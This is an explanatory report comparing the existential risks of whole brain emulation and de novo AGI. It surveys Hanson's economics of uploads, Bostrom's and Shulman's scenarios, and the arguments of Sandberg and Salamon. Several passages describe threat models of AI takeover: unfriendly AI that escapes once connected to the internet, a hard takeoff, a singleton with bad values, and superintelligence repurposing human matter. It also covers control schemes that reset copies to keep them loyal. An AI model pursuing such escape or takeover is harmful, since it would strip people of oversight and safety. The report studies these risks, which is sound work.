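# Uploads first or AI first: comparing the existential risks of whole brain emulation and artificial general intelligence

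## What uploads and friendly AI are, and what coming "first" means

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a mind. A laboratory would scan a person's brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on a computer, where it should behave as that person would. The running mind is called an upload, an emulation, or an "em". Nobody has uploaded a human being yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the better-known goal, is a machine that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Most people who pursue AGI design or train their systems from scratch rather than copy a brain, and such systems are known as de novo AI.

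Since the 1990s, a small number of economists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about whether humanity should hope for uploads or de novo AI first. Machine minds at or above the human level could come to decide what happens to everyone else, so what they want matters a great deal. An upload starts with a person's desires, whereas de novo AI starts with whatever goals its makers manage to give it. Many people have seen this as a clear reason to prefer uploads, but the answer depends in good part on how the comparison is set up, and it is easy to set it up unfairly.

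### Scanning, interpreting and running a brain

The usual technical reference is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that came out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It distinguishes a simulation, which mimics outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal chain of causes that leads to them, at some suitable level of detail. A program that emulates an old computer copies what the processor and memory do with stored information and ignores the electronics underneath. A brain emulator would do the same for nerve cells.

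The work starts with a scan, in which technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into manageable pieces and image each one. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, so the workshop's participants settled on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. In 2008 only electron microscopy could follow individual connections at that scale, and it shows little of the tissue's chemistry. Scanning a living brain without destroying it looked much harder, and the roadmap mostly assumes that scanning will destroy the brain.

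In the next step, interpretation, software cleans up the images, traces each cell through the stack, finds the synapses (the junctions where cells pass signals), sorts cells into types and estimates how each part responds to its inputs. This step must produce more than a connectome, which is a map of neurons and their connections. Biologists published the complete wiring of the 302 neurons in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 1986, but Sandberg and Bostrom noted more than twenty years later that the field still lacked detailed measurements of how those neurons behave electrically.

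Then a computer runs the model, updating every part from moment to moment. The simulated brain also needs input and output, which requires a simulated body and surroundings, or at least a robot.

Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail at which a brain might be emulated, from abstract modules down to quantum physics. An informal poll at the workshop suggested that the fourth, fifth or sixth would be enough (networks of firing neurons, the electrical behaviour of their membranes, and the concentrations of chemicals inside them). This assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that somewhere above the level of atoms there is a cut-off below which finer detail stops affecting what the brain does. They concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains have no such cut-off.

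In principle, an engineer with a full inventory of a brain's parts and the local rules by which they interact can emulate it without knowing why it is intelligent or kind. No one has to define human values such as fairness, because they are copied along with the rest of the brain. If the copy includes everything that shapes a woman's behaviour, it includes whatever makes her care about her children. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concluded that uploads "have our values", which makes them a relatively known quantity.

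It is an inference, though, and it holds only for a faithful copy. Sandberg and Bostrom's test for emulating an individual requires activity characteristic of that particular brain and most of its memories and skills, but it does not mention values. One level lower on their scale is an emulation with the full range of behaviour typical of the species, which would be a human sort of mind without any particular person's character. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom accepted that a good enough process could preserve someone's beliefs, desires and personality, but he thought it more likely that a cruder process would come earlier and produce a distorted, only partly human mind. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, raises the concern that an upload may be able to do economically useful work well before it is faithful enough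 to share the original person's conscience.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) acknowledges that human values may also include aggression and a taste for power. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), even a perfect copy of a decent person might act less morally than the original, because it would have new abilities and be in a strange environment. This supports only the modest claim that a faithful upload starts with a human's values.

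### De novo, friendly and neuromorphic AI

De novo AI has no such starting point. Its designers choose its original motivations, and Bostrom's paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* treats that choice as crucial, since a machine far more intelligent than people might become impossible to stop. An AI whose designers choose well is called Friendly AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which introduced the idea at length, describes it by its effects, as AI that can at least make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people without harming them. Yudkowsky ruled out solutions that work only while the machine is weak or misinformed.

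Nine years later, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) described friendly AI as having benevolent motivations that stay reliably stable while the system improves itself. The paper treats stability as the more natural half of the problem. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, because he does not want people to die, and most agents that can foresee the effect of a change to their own goals should refuse in the same way. It is harder to pick out, from an enormous range of possible minds, one that wants the right things to begin with. People cannot identify their own values by introspection, so a programmer has no list to type in. The paper adds that a fixed list would be undesirable anyway, since an AI that held firmly to the explicit morality of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

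In this report, friendly AI means de novo AI that is powerful enough to shape the future and has goals that are reliably good for humanity. Later writers mostly use "aligned" AI to mean much the same thing.

Neuromorphic AI is a route between copying a brain and ignoring it. It borrows principles or parts from the brain without copying any person. A team might reach it through partial emulation, a working model of some of the brain's mechanisms but not of a whole mind. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, followed Bostrom in ranking neuromorphic AI as the most dangerous of the three routes. In his J-shaped curve, expected safety falls as designs grow more brain-like, because they become messier and harder to align. Very close to an exact copy, it rises above its starting level because the human safeguards are copied too. The *AGI Safety Literature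 Review* also reports a contrary proposal, which favours brain-inspired designs on the grounds that people could use their extensive knowledge of human drives to foresee problems.

All these minds are software, so whoever holds the file can copy it as quickly as any other file or move it to a faster machine. Salamon argued that if spare hardware had piled up beforehand, the first digital mind could turn into billions very quickly. Eth cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that uploads might typically think about a thousand times faster than people do, which would fit more than two and a half years of thought into one day. A workforce made of copies of one mind may also find it easier to coordinate. All of this applies to both uploads and AI, so copying and speed are not a special advantage or danger of either. The two may differ in self-improvement. Salamon likened the brain to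 badly tangled code, and Eth expects that people trying to raise an upload's intelligence would make slower progress than a de novo AI rewriting itself.

### An uneven contrast

People often put the choice as "uploads first or friendly AI first", which compares the arrival of a technology with a successful outcome. "Uploads first" includes both faithful and botched copies, whether the people uploaded are exceptionally good or simply able to pay. "Friendly AI first" assumes that someone has built AGI and has also solved the hardest problem connected with it. Friendly AI is therefore better almost by definition, but the comparison gives no guidance because nobody can choose to have friendly AI. A society can at most choose to let AI come first and then hope, or work, for the friendly kind. A person could be sure that friendly AI would bring about a wonderful future and still think AI first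 a terrible bet if its makers had, say, a one in ten chance of getting it right.

A fair comparison therefore sets uploads first against AI first, whether or not the AI is friendly. Eth compares them this way, with emulation arriving first in one scenario and de novo AGI in the other. One can also compare successful outcomes for both technologies. Yudkowsky and colleagues came near to this in 2010, when they listed "stable brain emulations" next to friendly AI as a research programme. They meant uploads of people with known motivations, together with methods for preventing dangerous evolutionary dynamics and laws to steer the consequences. This is a far more demanding target than producing the first upload, so comparing it with unfriendly AI biases the comparison in favour of uploads.

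"First" refers to the first human-level machine minds, whose arrival is the first transition. If those minds are uploads, they can include researchers who work on AI. Salamon therefore called emulation an unstable state, one that leads either to AGI or to some lasting halt in research. The second transition is the later arrival of powerful de novo AI in a world that already has uploads. If de novo AI comes first, uploads may still follow, but the more powerful technology will already exist.

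The gap between the two arrivals matters as much as the order. Eth observes that Hanson's picture of a society run by uploads requires a long gap, because uploads would have to become cheaper than human workers, and the economy would have to settle around them, before anyone built another kind of AGI. If the gap were only a few months, uploads coming first might change very little. Neuromorphic AI could also arrive before either, even if people had planned only for those two.

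### Product, world and effort

Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from people answering different questions. One is whether a faithful upload is less likely to do terrible things than a finished AI. Another is how likely humanity is to get through everything that happens afterwards if uploads come first, or if AI does. A third is whether funding brain emulation research now reduces the risk. An answer to one of these questions does not answer the others.

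Opinion leans towards uploads as the safer product, but it is not unanimous. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* sensibly requires only that uploads be safer than the other routes to AGI, and ordinary human failings do not disqualify them. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* left open whether any mathematical guarantee about AI would ever deserve more trust than a brain emulation. But a more recent memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, finds that emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI.

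Whether an uploads-first world would be safer than an AI-first world is harder to judge, because the answer also depends on the second transition, from uploads to de novo AI. Eth, who favours uploads, accepts that this later transition would probably be much more dangerous than the arrival of uploads, but he argues that uploads would handle it better than biological humans could. Bostrom is less optimistic, according to the summary in *Superintelligence 27*. He thinks emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on total risk is unclear once the second is included. Someone could therefore trust an upload more than an AI and still expect the uploads-first world to be more dangerous.

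Effort brings in two further unknowns, namely whether the money changes the order of arrival and what else it produces on the way. Emulation needs computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and Salamon pointed out that progress in any of them also speeds up brain-like AI. Of everything in her talk, the part she felt least certain about was whether anyone could make emulation come first. The name for the side effect is spillover. According to Eth, it led Bostrom to suggest that even a person who thinks uploads safer than de novo AI might do better to promote de novo AI, so as to avoid the neuromorphic kind. The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* has the same split in a starker form: a true human upload would be a great help to humanity, and serious progress towards one would probably make things worse. (Feasibility bears on this as well.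 At a workshop that *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes, participants rated emulation potentially the most impactful neuroscience-related approach to AI safety and also the least technically feasible.)

Conversely, brain research might lower risk even if no upload ever runs. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes an idea in which AI designers use the motives common to all mammals' neural circuitry as a first guess at human values, then let the machine learn the details from human behaviour.

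### Survival and the best attainable future

"Safer" can mean either a lower existential risk or a better chance of utopia. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe, even if billions of people lived under it. Utopia here means a future close to the best attainable, which requires much more than survival.

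The philosopher Chalmers (2016) lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. The first danger he lists is the end of the human race. Salamon sorted the possible long-term outcomes into totalitarianism, human extinction, an uncontrolled intelligence explosion and a controlled one, and asked whether developing uploads first makes the better outcomes easier to reach. Only the controlled explosion has much prospect of leading to utopia, and even then the result depends on who is in control and what they want.

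A path can do well on one measure and badly on the other because some futures are neither catastrophic nor utopian. Suppose one path has a 10% chance of existential catastrophe and a 10% chance of utopia, and otherwise leads to a tolerable but mediocre future, while another has a 40% chance of catastrophe and a 50% chance of utopia. Someone who wants above all to avoid catastrophe would choose the first path, while someone who counts only the very good futures would choose the second.

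Both cases appear in the debate. AI first could have the wider spread of outcomes, since a friendly AI might carry humanity close to the best it can reach and an unfriendly one might kill everybody. A world of uploads might preserve recognisably human minds for a very long time and still fall well short of utopia, if competition among them wore away the things that make their lives worth living. How much the two measures differ depends on how strictly one reads "most of humanity's potential". On a strict enough reading, a comfortable, stagnant future counts as an existential catastrophe, and very few outcomes lie between catastrophe and the best humanity can reach.

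## 1994 to 2010: an economy of uploads and the pressure on human values

The worry that competition among uploads might gradually destroy what makes their lives good dates from the essay that opened the debate. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if designing a human-level mind from scratch turned out to be one of the hardest problems people ever face, while copying a brain unit by unit was merely hard. After nine years of AI research, he thought this rather likely. Human labour would then still be valuable when the first uploads arrived, because no other machine could replace it, and uploads could do the same work. Most of his forecast follows from this and from the low cost of copying software.

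### From cheap copies to subsistence wages

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is offered a free copy of herself. The copy would have to start without her possessions, spouse or job, but it would have all her training and could begin work at once. She might agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living, which depends partly on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could borrow the money for its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings, so no one would need to fund it as a gift.

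The same reasoning applies to the next copy. Each new lawyer lowers the wage a little, but an upload who accepts the argument will keep copying herself until the wage reaches her minimum. Most uploads might refuse, but Hanson's argument requires only a few who accept, provided they are too numerous to collude to keep wages up. The wage for the whole trade then falls to about the lowest that any of them will take.

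Some invented numbers show how fast this could go. Suppose a million human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year each, and clients spend $100 billion a year on contract law however many lawyers there are, so doubling the number of lawyers halves the wage. Each upload does one lawyer's work, costs $1,000 a year to run, and will work for that amount. There is one upload at the start, and copying doubles the number every month.

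| Months | Uploads | Yearly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100,000 |
| 10 | about 1,000 | $99,900 |
| 17 | 131,000 | $88,400 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | $48,800 |
| 23 | 8.4 million | $10,700 |
| 26 | 67 million | $1,470 |

The wage barely moves for well over a year, then drops from $88,400 to $1,000 in under ten months. It reaches $1,000 during the twenty-seventh month, and copying stops. By month 23 few human lawyers could live on the wage, but it is still more than ten times what a copy costs to run, so lenders still have a strong incentive to fund more copies. The table assumes that all the human lawyers keep working. Most would have quit by the later rows, but this hardly changes the end point.

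A much lower running cost would not change the timing much. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), an exchange with the bioethicist James Hughes, Hanson suggested that unregulated wages might be $1 a year. At that running cost, wages would keep falling for ten more months. The doubling time matters far more. If the number of uploads doubled once a year, wages would take almost 27 years to fall to $1,000, and governments would have time to respond. The timing also depends on how much wages fall as the workforce grows. If each doubling of the workforce cut wages by a fifth instead of a half, the fall would take about 41 months and require more than a trillion uploads.

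### Which values spread

The values of a profession can change without anyone in it changing her mind. Suppose that 1,000 lawyers become uploads, and that 999 of them stop copying themselves once the wage falls below $20,000, while one continues until it falls to $1,000. The wage falls to $20,000 when there are five million lawyers. All the later growth, up to 100 million, comes from the one who continues, so her copies end up as at least 95% of the profession.

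Hanson described this as the return of Darwinian evolution to human history. Evolution takes many generations to change biological people, and the world now changes too fast for it to keep up. Uploads could multiply as fast as factories could build their hardware, and each copy would start with exactly its parent's values. Investors would speed up this selection by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, because those people's copies would be the most likely to repay their loans.

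Hanson expected selection to favour uploads whose values brought their lineage the highest financial return over the long term. Lineages that copied themselves recklessly would grow for a while and then run short of money. Leisure would survive where it made workers more productive, but other "frills" would disappear. Successful uploads would also tend to see the end of a copy as no worse than forgetting a party because they had drunk too much. He thought the wish for children might be the hardest value to change, although children would usually be a bad investment when anyone could copy a trained adult.

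The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), objected that employers would mostly copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Hanson had already granted part of this in a talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), where he said that firms would pick perhaps a few hundred people out of seven billion for their intelligence, conscientiousness and adaptability. He still expected the copies to fall in love, argue and gossip. If Caplan is right, even faithful copies could preserve only a small part of the range of human character.

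### Why Hanson expected most people to gain

In 1994 Hanson argued that cheap uploads would lower the market value of human labour but raise the total value of everything people own, including land, company shares and loans to uploads. Someone who owned a mix of these assets could stop working and keep getting richer. Individual copies would be poorer, but he compared the choice to make them to that of parents who give up money and leisure to have children.

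Hanson (1998) then put the intuition into a standard growth model. *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* reported that growth rates could easily rise tenfold or more, while wages and consumption per mind could fall as fast as computer prices. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he suggested that the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, might start doubling every month or even every week. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so machines that factories could build to replace workers would remove the main limit on growth. If an investment kept pace with an economy that doubled monthly, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year, but a person with no investments would have no returns and no wage.

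Hanson therefore advised people to diversify their assets early. If voters insisted on action, he thought governments should tax uploads and their copies to compensate the losers, although he pointed out that, per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He didn't want politicians to delay uploading, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. The first uploads could then run faster and fill more jobs when they arrived, which would make the change more sudden and less equal.

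Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, kept this core and made it much more specific. Once firms have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds, he expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, a clan being all the copies of one person. Copies that last only for a short task do most of the work. The workers are poor in that they spend nearly all their income on staying in existence, but they need not feel hunger, pain or sickness, and they spend their leisure in comfortable virtual worlds. Hanson also narrowed his advice on research to speeding up the modelling of brain cells, because if those models were the last piece to arrive, the transition would take everybody by surprise.

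Hanson said in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that the whole era might last only a year or two. An upload that thinks a thousand times faster than a human would experience that as one or two thousand years.

How close wages get to subsistence matters a great deal. In a 2016 review of *The Age of Em*, Bayesian Investor complained that Hanson only hints at whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1%. A mind earning 50% above subsistence would have a third of its income to spare and could keep many unprofitable habits, while one earning 1% above could keep almost none.

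### What competition could remove

Hanson's uploads are overworked but recognisably human, partly because he assumes that nobody can usefully rearrange a brain. In *The Age of Em* he expects them to be less inclined towards art, sex or parenting, but thinks they are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. Bostrom's 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* considers what could happen if minds could be usefully rearranged. In one scenario, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient standard modules, until complex and intelligent organisations remain but nobody in them is conscious. In another, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work, because play and humour no longer help anyone to compete. Competition could produce either result even if nobody wanted it. A mind that uses part of its hardware for enjoyment has less left for work, and in a tight enough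 market it is replaced by one that does not.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, identified a similar pressure that doesn't require redesigning the mind. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related uploads who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Its main advantage is that it can delete its members without resistance. People work far better at some moments than at others, so a group could save a worker's state at its freshest, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman estimated that this might multiply output severalfold on any task that takes less than about an hour. The group could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.

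At subsistence wages, even a small productivity advantage decides who survives. In the lawyer example, a copy ends up earning $1,000 and costing $1,000 to run. If a superorganism gets 10% more work out of the same hardware, it can pay $1,100 in rent for it. Uploads who care about their own survival still earn only $1,000, so they can no longer afford the hardware they run on.

Reason magazine's reviewer, in *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, doubted that anyone would consent to this and saw a huge potential source of conflict, since every short-lived copy would be a fully aware mind with its own identity. Shulman's fairly good answer was that a few consenting people are enough. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. That case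 involves a successor, though, so it is weaker evidence about whether people would die for a copy who is already living a separate life. On that question, Shulman pointed to soldiers who would give their lives for a country, and who might do so repeatedly if other copies could carry on their projects.

National laws might restrain superorganisms, but a country that allowed them could outgrow its rivals within weeks. It could also take greater risks in war. Shulman imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other with a surprise attack, but only by provoking retaliation that would kill 90% of its own inhabitants. Self-concerned individuals would face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism would lose members that it routinely deletes and replaces anyway, and could rebuild them on hardware bought with the spoils.

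Copies' readiness to be deleted also makes them trustworthy. A state could test one mind exhaustively, save it, and fill its police and bureaucracy with billions of copies, replacing each after a short time so that its loyalties couldn't drift. There might be one such official for every resident. Shulman thought this could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, or equally well sustain a permanent tyranny.

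Two states that distrust each other could use the same method to keep a treaty. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams. The teams would work inside software that both sides could examine, and would send out only short, public messages. Regular resets to a saved state would stop the inspectors from carrying secrets home. Enough such agreements would create a singleton, a single dominant power, which could then limit the competition that Bostrom feared. Shulman concluded that superorganisms raise the risk of a singleton with bad values but lower the risk of endless competition with no singleton. Because uploads might acquire quite inhuman values before they reached such an agreement, he proposed choosing and testing the earliest ones for benevolence.

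### Regulation, property and the number of competitors

Hanson started from a lightly regulated market because economists find it the easiest case to analyse, but said he was not recommending it. In their debate, Hughes proposed strong regulation, including control of the upload population and laws that reserve at least 30% of an upload's computing time for its own enrichment. Hanson replied that wages could stay far above the cost of an upload only if the law prevented the vast majority of possible uploads from existing. He doubted that regulation could raise wages more than tenfold, because evasion would become more profitable as wages rose further above that cost. This difficulty is serious but mainly one of enforcement, and four years later Shulman described inspectors who might be able to overcome it.

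The argument also depends on competition among the owners of scans. A single firm or state that owned every usable scan could limit the number of copies and keep the price of their work high. The owner's power would then be a greater danger than subsistence wages.

Hanson's assumptions about property are the weakest part of his argument. He expected uploads to respect human wealth and compared them to short people, who do not rise up and kill tall people because they find it hard to coordinate and have tall friends. But copies of one mind might coordinate very well, as Shulman argued, and few of them would ever meet a human. Hanson's claim that copies would find their lives worth living also depends on uploads having the right to refuse to be copied. If the law let owners copy a mind without its consent, wages could fall just as far even if the copies' lives were not worth living. Hanson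 replied in 2016 that low wages remove most of the profit from slavery. That weakens the motive for slavery but does not protect anyone already enslaved.

### A catastrophe, or a future some would accept

Hughes called the scenario an existential risk and likened it to a runaway AI made up of many viral egos instead of a single machine. Hanson thought creating lives worth living is good in itself, so preventing vast numbers of uploads from existing would be a real loss. Philosophers call the underlying issue the repugnant conclusion, the claim that an enormous population of lives barely worth living can be better than a small population of excellent ones. Hanson said it had never seemed repugnant to him. Caplan, in another post at Econlib (2016), thought Hanson's lurid language obscured a very bright future for biological humans.

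Subsistence wages alone would not be an existential catastrophe. Hanson notes that most people before the industrial era lived on them, and the uploads he describes enjoy comforts that those people never had. A year or two of such an economy need not ruin the future if something better can follow. The outcomes Bostrom describes are much worse, because a population that has lost consciousness or enjoyment has no reason to bring them back, so the loss could be permanent. A permanent loss of this kind would be an existential catastrophe under the report's definition, however rich the economy became.

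These problems count against uploads in particular only if AI first would avoid them. Hanson's 1998 model applies to both uploads and AI, since it requires only machines that can substitute for human workers. If many rival owners ran de novo AI, wages would fall in much the same way, and the minds under competitive pressure might lack human values from the start. A friendly AI strong enough to act as a singleton could stop the competition, but its makers would first have to make it friendly.

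## 2009 to 2012: why many researchers hoped that uploads would come first

By 2009 many of the people who worried most about unfriendly AI doubted that anyone would learn to make AI friendly in time, and they hoped that uploads would come first. The usual evidence for this is an informal poll at a workshop connected with that year's Singularity Summit, a New York conference on machine intelligence. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon 2011), a conference talk abstract, reported that the "vast majority" of participants thought emulation would allow a safer entry to AGI.

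### What the poll can show

The poll is weak evidence. Salamon describes it in one sentence, without giving the number of participants or the wording of the question. People who were there later gave slightly different accounts. One remembered that everyone wished for uploads first, while another remembered a few exceptions, all of whom were building AGI but not working on making it friendly.

According to the second account, the majority included everyone present from the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), which worked on friendly AI. Their preference carries some weight because it was for a technology other than their own. But anyone who works on friendly AI probably thinks unfriendly AI is very dangerous, so most alternatives would have looked good to them.

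Anyone who came to the workshop from the Summit had also just heard the case for uploads. The programme, *Singularity Summit 2009*, lists Salamon near the start, then Sandberg on a technical roadmap for emulation, then the neuroscientist Randal Koene on why people need emulation "as a species and as individuals". *Reason* reported Salamon's warning that smarter machines might get rid of humans because our matter could serve their goals better if rearranged.

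AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes a more careful poll from the same year. Most of the respondents did AI research. They gave best estimates with confidence levels around them, and they judged how likely a very bad outcome would be if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built the first AGI. Salamon reports only which order the workshop's participants thought safer.

A vote for uploads also doesn't imply support for building them. Some of the same people thought pushing emulation research was a mistake, because they expected spillover from it to produce dangerous brain-like AI first. The poll is best read as a sign that a small and unusually worried group feared uploads less than AI.

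### The fear of a sudden takeoff

Sandberg (2011) set out the group's reasons in more detail in a mailing-list message, *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?* He called it a loose summary of two or three years of discussion at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute. He was answering Richard Loosemore, who had reached the opposite conclusion. Loosemore thought designers could potentially control what an AGI wants, whereas nobody could control the motives of an unmodified uploaded human.

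Sandberg replied that this kind of control requires designers to predict that a given motivation is safe and then put it into the machine correctly. He called the prediction an "inverse ethics problem", in which designers have an incomplete list of acceptable behaviours and must find a motivation that produces all of them and never leads to misbehaviour in situations no one has thought of. Putting the motivation into the machine is a more ordinary difficulty but still a serious one, because companies under competitive pressure may not want to take the trouble and programmers make mistakes.

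A mistake would matter most in a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves itself so fast that society has no time to react. One project would probably be well ahead of the others, so a single set of goals would direct most of the future. Sandberg expected the brain's tangled design to slow uploads' self-improvement, so that they would gain power mainly by running faster or making more copies. Many people with different motives would share power. He pointed out that humanity has plenty of experience using police and markets to build working societies "out of unfriendly humans", and that these methods would still work on uploads but not on a lone superintelligence.

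This is a good answer to Loosemore, because a motive that people understand and can restrain may be safer than one they could in theory have designed perfectly. But the argument depends heavily on how likely a hard takeoff is, and Sandberg thought a soft one much more likely. He accepted that if AI could only develop gradually, people would have time to notice and correct bad motives, and the AI scenario would resemble the upload one.

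Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that AI leads to catastrophe in 80% of hard takeoffs and 20% of soft ones, and that uploads lead to catastrophe 20% of the time. If hard and soft takeoffs are equally likely, AI first carries a 50% risk, which is 30 points worse than uploads. If only one takeoff in ten is hard, AI first carries a 26% risk, and the advantage of uploads shrinks to six points. (Both figures leave out the danger from AI that uploads might build later.)

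Sandberg said that upgrades to uploads would be slow relative to the timescales of "at least the emulation society", but those timescales may be much shorter than human ones. If uploads think a thousand times faster than biological people, they would experience ten years in less than four days. A transition that gives uploads plenty of time to adjust could therefore be over before a human parliament has met.

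### A thousand uploads or one AI

In 2010 a proposal for hedging humanity's bets circulated online and turned the general preference for uploads into a plan. It started from the premise that friendly AI is probably much harder to build than unfriendly AI, so people may well fail to build it in time. But the world already has many reasonably stable and sane human minds, and uploading would speed them up without anyone having to invent a new kind of mind. It would also bring most of the practical benefits people want from friendly AI, including very long lives, and leave more time to work on the rest.

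The proposal then compared two scenarios, assuming for the sake of argument that both technologies were equally easy. In the first, scientists build an AI that they believe is friendly, examine it as well as they can, and connect it to the internet. In the second, they upload a thousand of the best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people. If the scientists are wrong about the AI, nothing can stop it, whereas if a few of the uploads turn out to be sociopaths, the others can restrain them. The proposal also described one drawback of uploads, which is that a cruel human mind might take an interest in torture that an indifferent AI would not.

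The comparison is persuasive as long as failures are few and independent. If each of the thousand uploads has a 1% chance of being dangerous, about ten will be, and the others will outnumber them 99 to one. Numbers offer much less protection if all the scans share a flaw, or if uploads can copy themselves freely, because one dangerous upload needs only ten doublings to outnumber the original thousand. So the plan's safety depends at least as much on preventing uploads from copying themselves at will as on the choice of people. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets a whole society of uploads against a single AI. A thousand different AIs that could check one another would be a fairer match, although they might all fail in the same way if no one knows how to make AI friendly.

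Critics also raised practical objections. Some expected engineered AI to arrive long before brain emulation, much as engineers built aeroplanes without copying birds, so they thought funding emulation would waste money. Another critic accepted many of the advantages of uploads but argued that an extra dollar would do more for friendly AI, because very few people worked on it and quite a few already worked on emulation. One can hold this view and still hope that uploads come first.

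### Preparing for minds that people already understand

Salamon and Shulman made the fullest case in their 2011 talk on emulation as a platform for safe AGI. MIRI lists the talk as joint work from AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence, so they were addressing the profession that the poll's dissenters came from.

These researchers started from the premise that people know roughly what an upload will want, whereas few of the goals an AI might have are safe. Salamon acknowledged that human values were not enough to ensure safety, and showed a picture of marching soldiers to illustrate this.

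This familiarity makes it possible to prepare. Psychologists already know a lot about people, so institutions could decide years ahead how to choose candidates for scanning. They could also design rules under which an upload does best for itself by behaving well, which economists call incentive-compatible institutions. Preparation is much harder for an AI whose design does not exist yet. The difference matters most in an arms race, where a team that stops to work on safety may lose to one that doesn't. The leader would not have to stop for safety work that was finished before the race.

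Supporters added that a team that cuts corners on an emulation is more likely to produce a damaged, useless brain, whereas a de novo AI can work very well even if its developers neglect its goals. This argument applies only to gross errors, since a hurried team might well sell a capable copy with a damaged conscience. Preparing for uploads may also take longer than it sounds, since the laws might need decades of political work.

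In the talk, Salamon also discussed Shulman's method of filling each official's or inspector's role with copies of one exhaustively tested person. She compared the result to Foucault's account of the Panopticon, a prison whose design makes the inmates' behaviour predictable, and accepted that moral objections might rule the method out.

Other benefits would not require anything so sinister. Uploads could in principle live forever, which might make them more careful about the long term. They would also have seen one radical change in technology, so they might take the next one seriously. These are reasonable guesses about psychology, but someone who has come through one upheaval might just as easily become overconfident about the next.

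### Four years that become 4,000

Salamon noted in the talk that the United States built a nuclear bomb four years before any other country. If the first group to develop emulation had a similar lead, and could run its uploads at a thousand times human speed, its uploaded researchers would experience those four years as 4,000. They could use that time to design much more careful safety measures for AI.

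The amount of safety work that each uploaded researcher can do is the length of the lead, times the speed-up, times the share of their time that they spend on safety. The first two rows of the table below come from Salamon's talk, and the others are invented.

| Lead over rivals | Speed-up | Share spent on safety | Subjective years of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1,000 times | all | 4,000 |
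| 4 years | 100 times | all | 400 |
| 4 years | 1,000 times | 1% | 40 |
| 3 months | 1,000 times | 10% | 25 |
| 3 months | 10 times | 10% | 0.25 |

Forty years of work by a good team would still be valuable, so the argument can still hold if one number is disappointing. It fails when three are disappointing at once, as in the last row, where each researcher gets three months.

The speed-up depends on spare hardware. Running one mind a thousand times faster takes roughly as much computing as running a thousand minds at normal speed, so a large computer can do either only if emulating one mind at normal speed uses a small fraction of its capacity. This could happen if scanning or neuroscience were the last obstacle and computers had been improving in the meantime. If computing power were the last obstacle, the first uploads might run at human speed or slower, and a four-year lead would give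 them four years or less of thinking time.

The lead must also be over everyone who could build dangerous AI, including companies that have never scanned a brain. If a laboratory were four years ahead of all its rivals in emulation but an AI company were six months from AGI, the laboratory's uploads would have at most 500 subjective years before AGI arrived. Theft could end the lead sooner, because a rival who stole the files would only need computers to run them.

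Whoever controlled the uploads would also have to be willing to spend the time on safety. A government that had just won an arms race might prefer to have its new researchers work on weapons, and a company might prefer products. The researchers would also have to stay sane and committed for far longer than any human institution has lasted. Regularly resetting them to a saved copy could stop their goals from drifting, but each reset would erase whatever they had learned since the save. A 4,000-year project would therefore have to rely mostly on written notes, which each fresh copy would read and continue.

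### When extra speed helps

The best reply of the period was that uploading would bring the danger from AI sooner without changing the odds of disaster. An uploaded researcher would be no wiser or saner than before, and would still need the same theory of how to make an AI friendly. If uploads could find that theory a thousand times sooner, other uploads could build an unsafe AI a thousand times sooner too.

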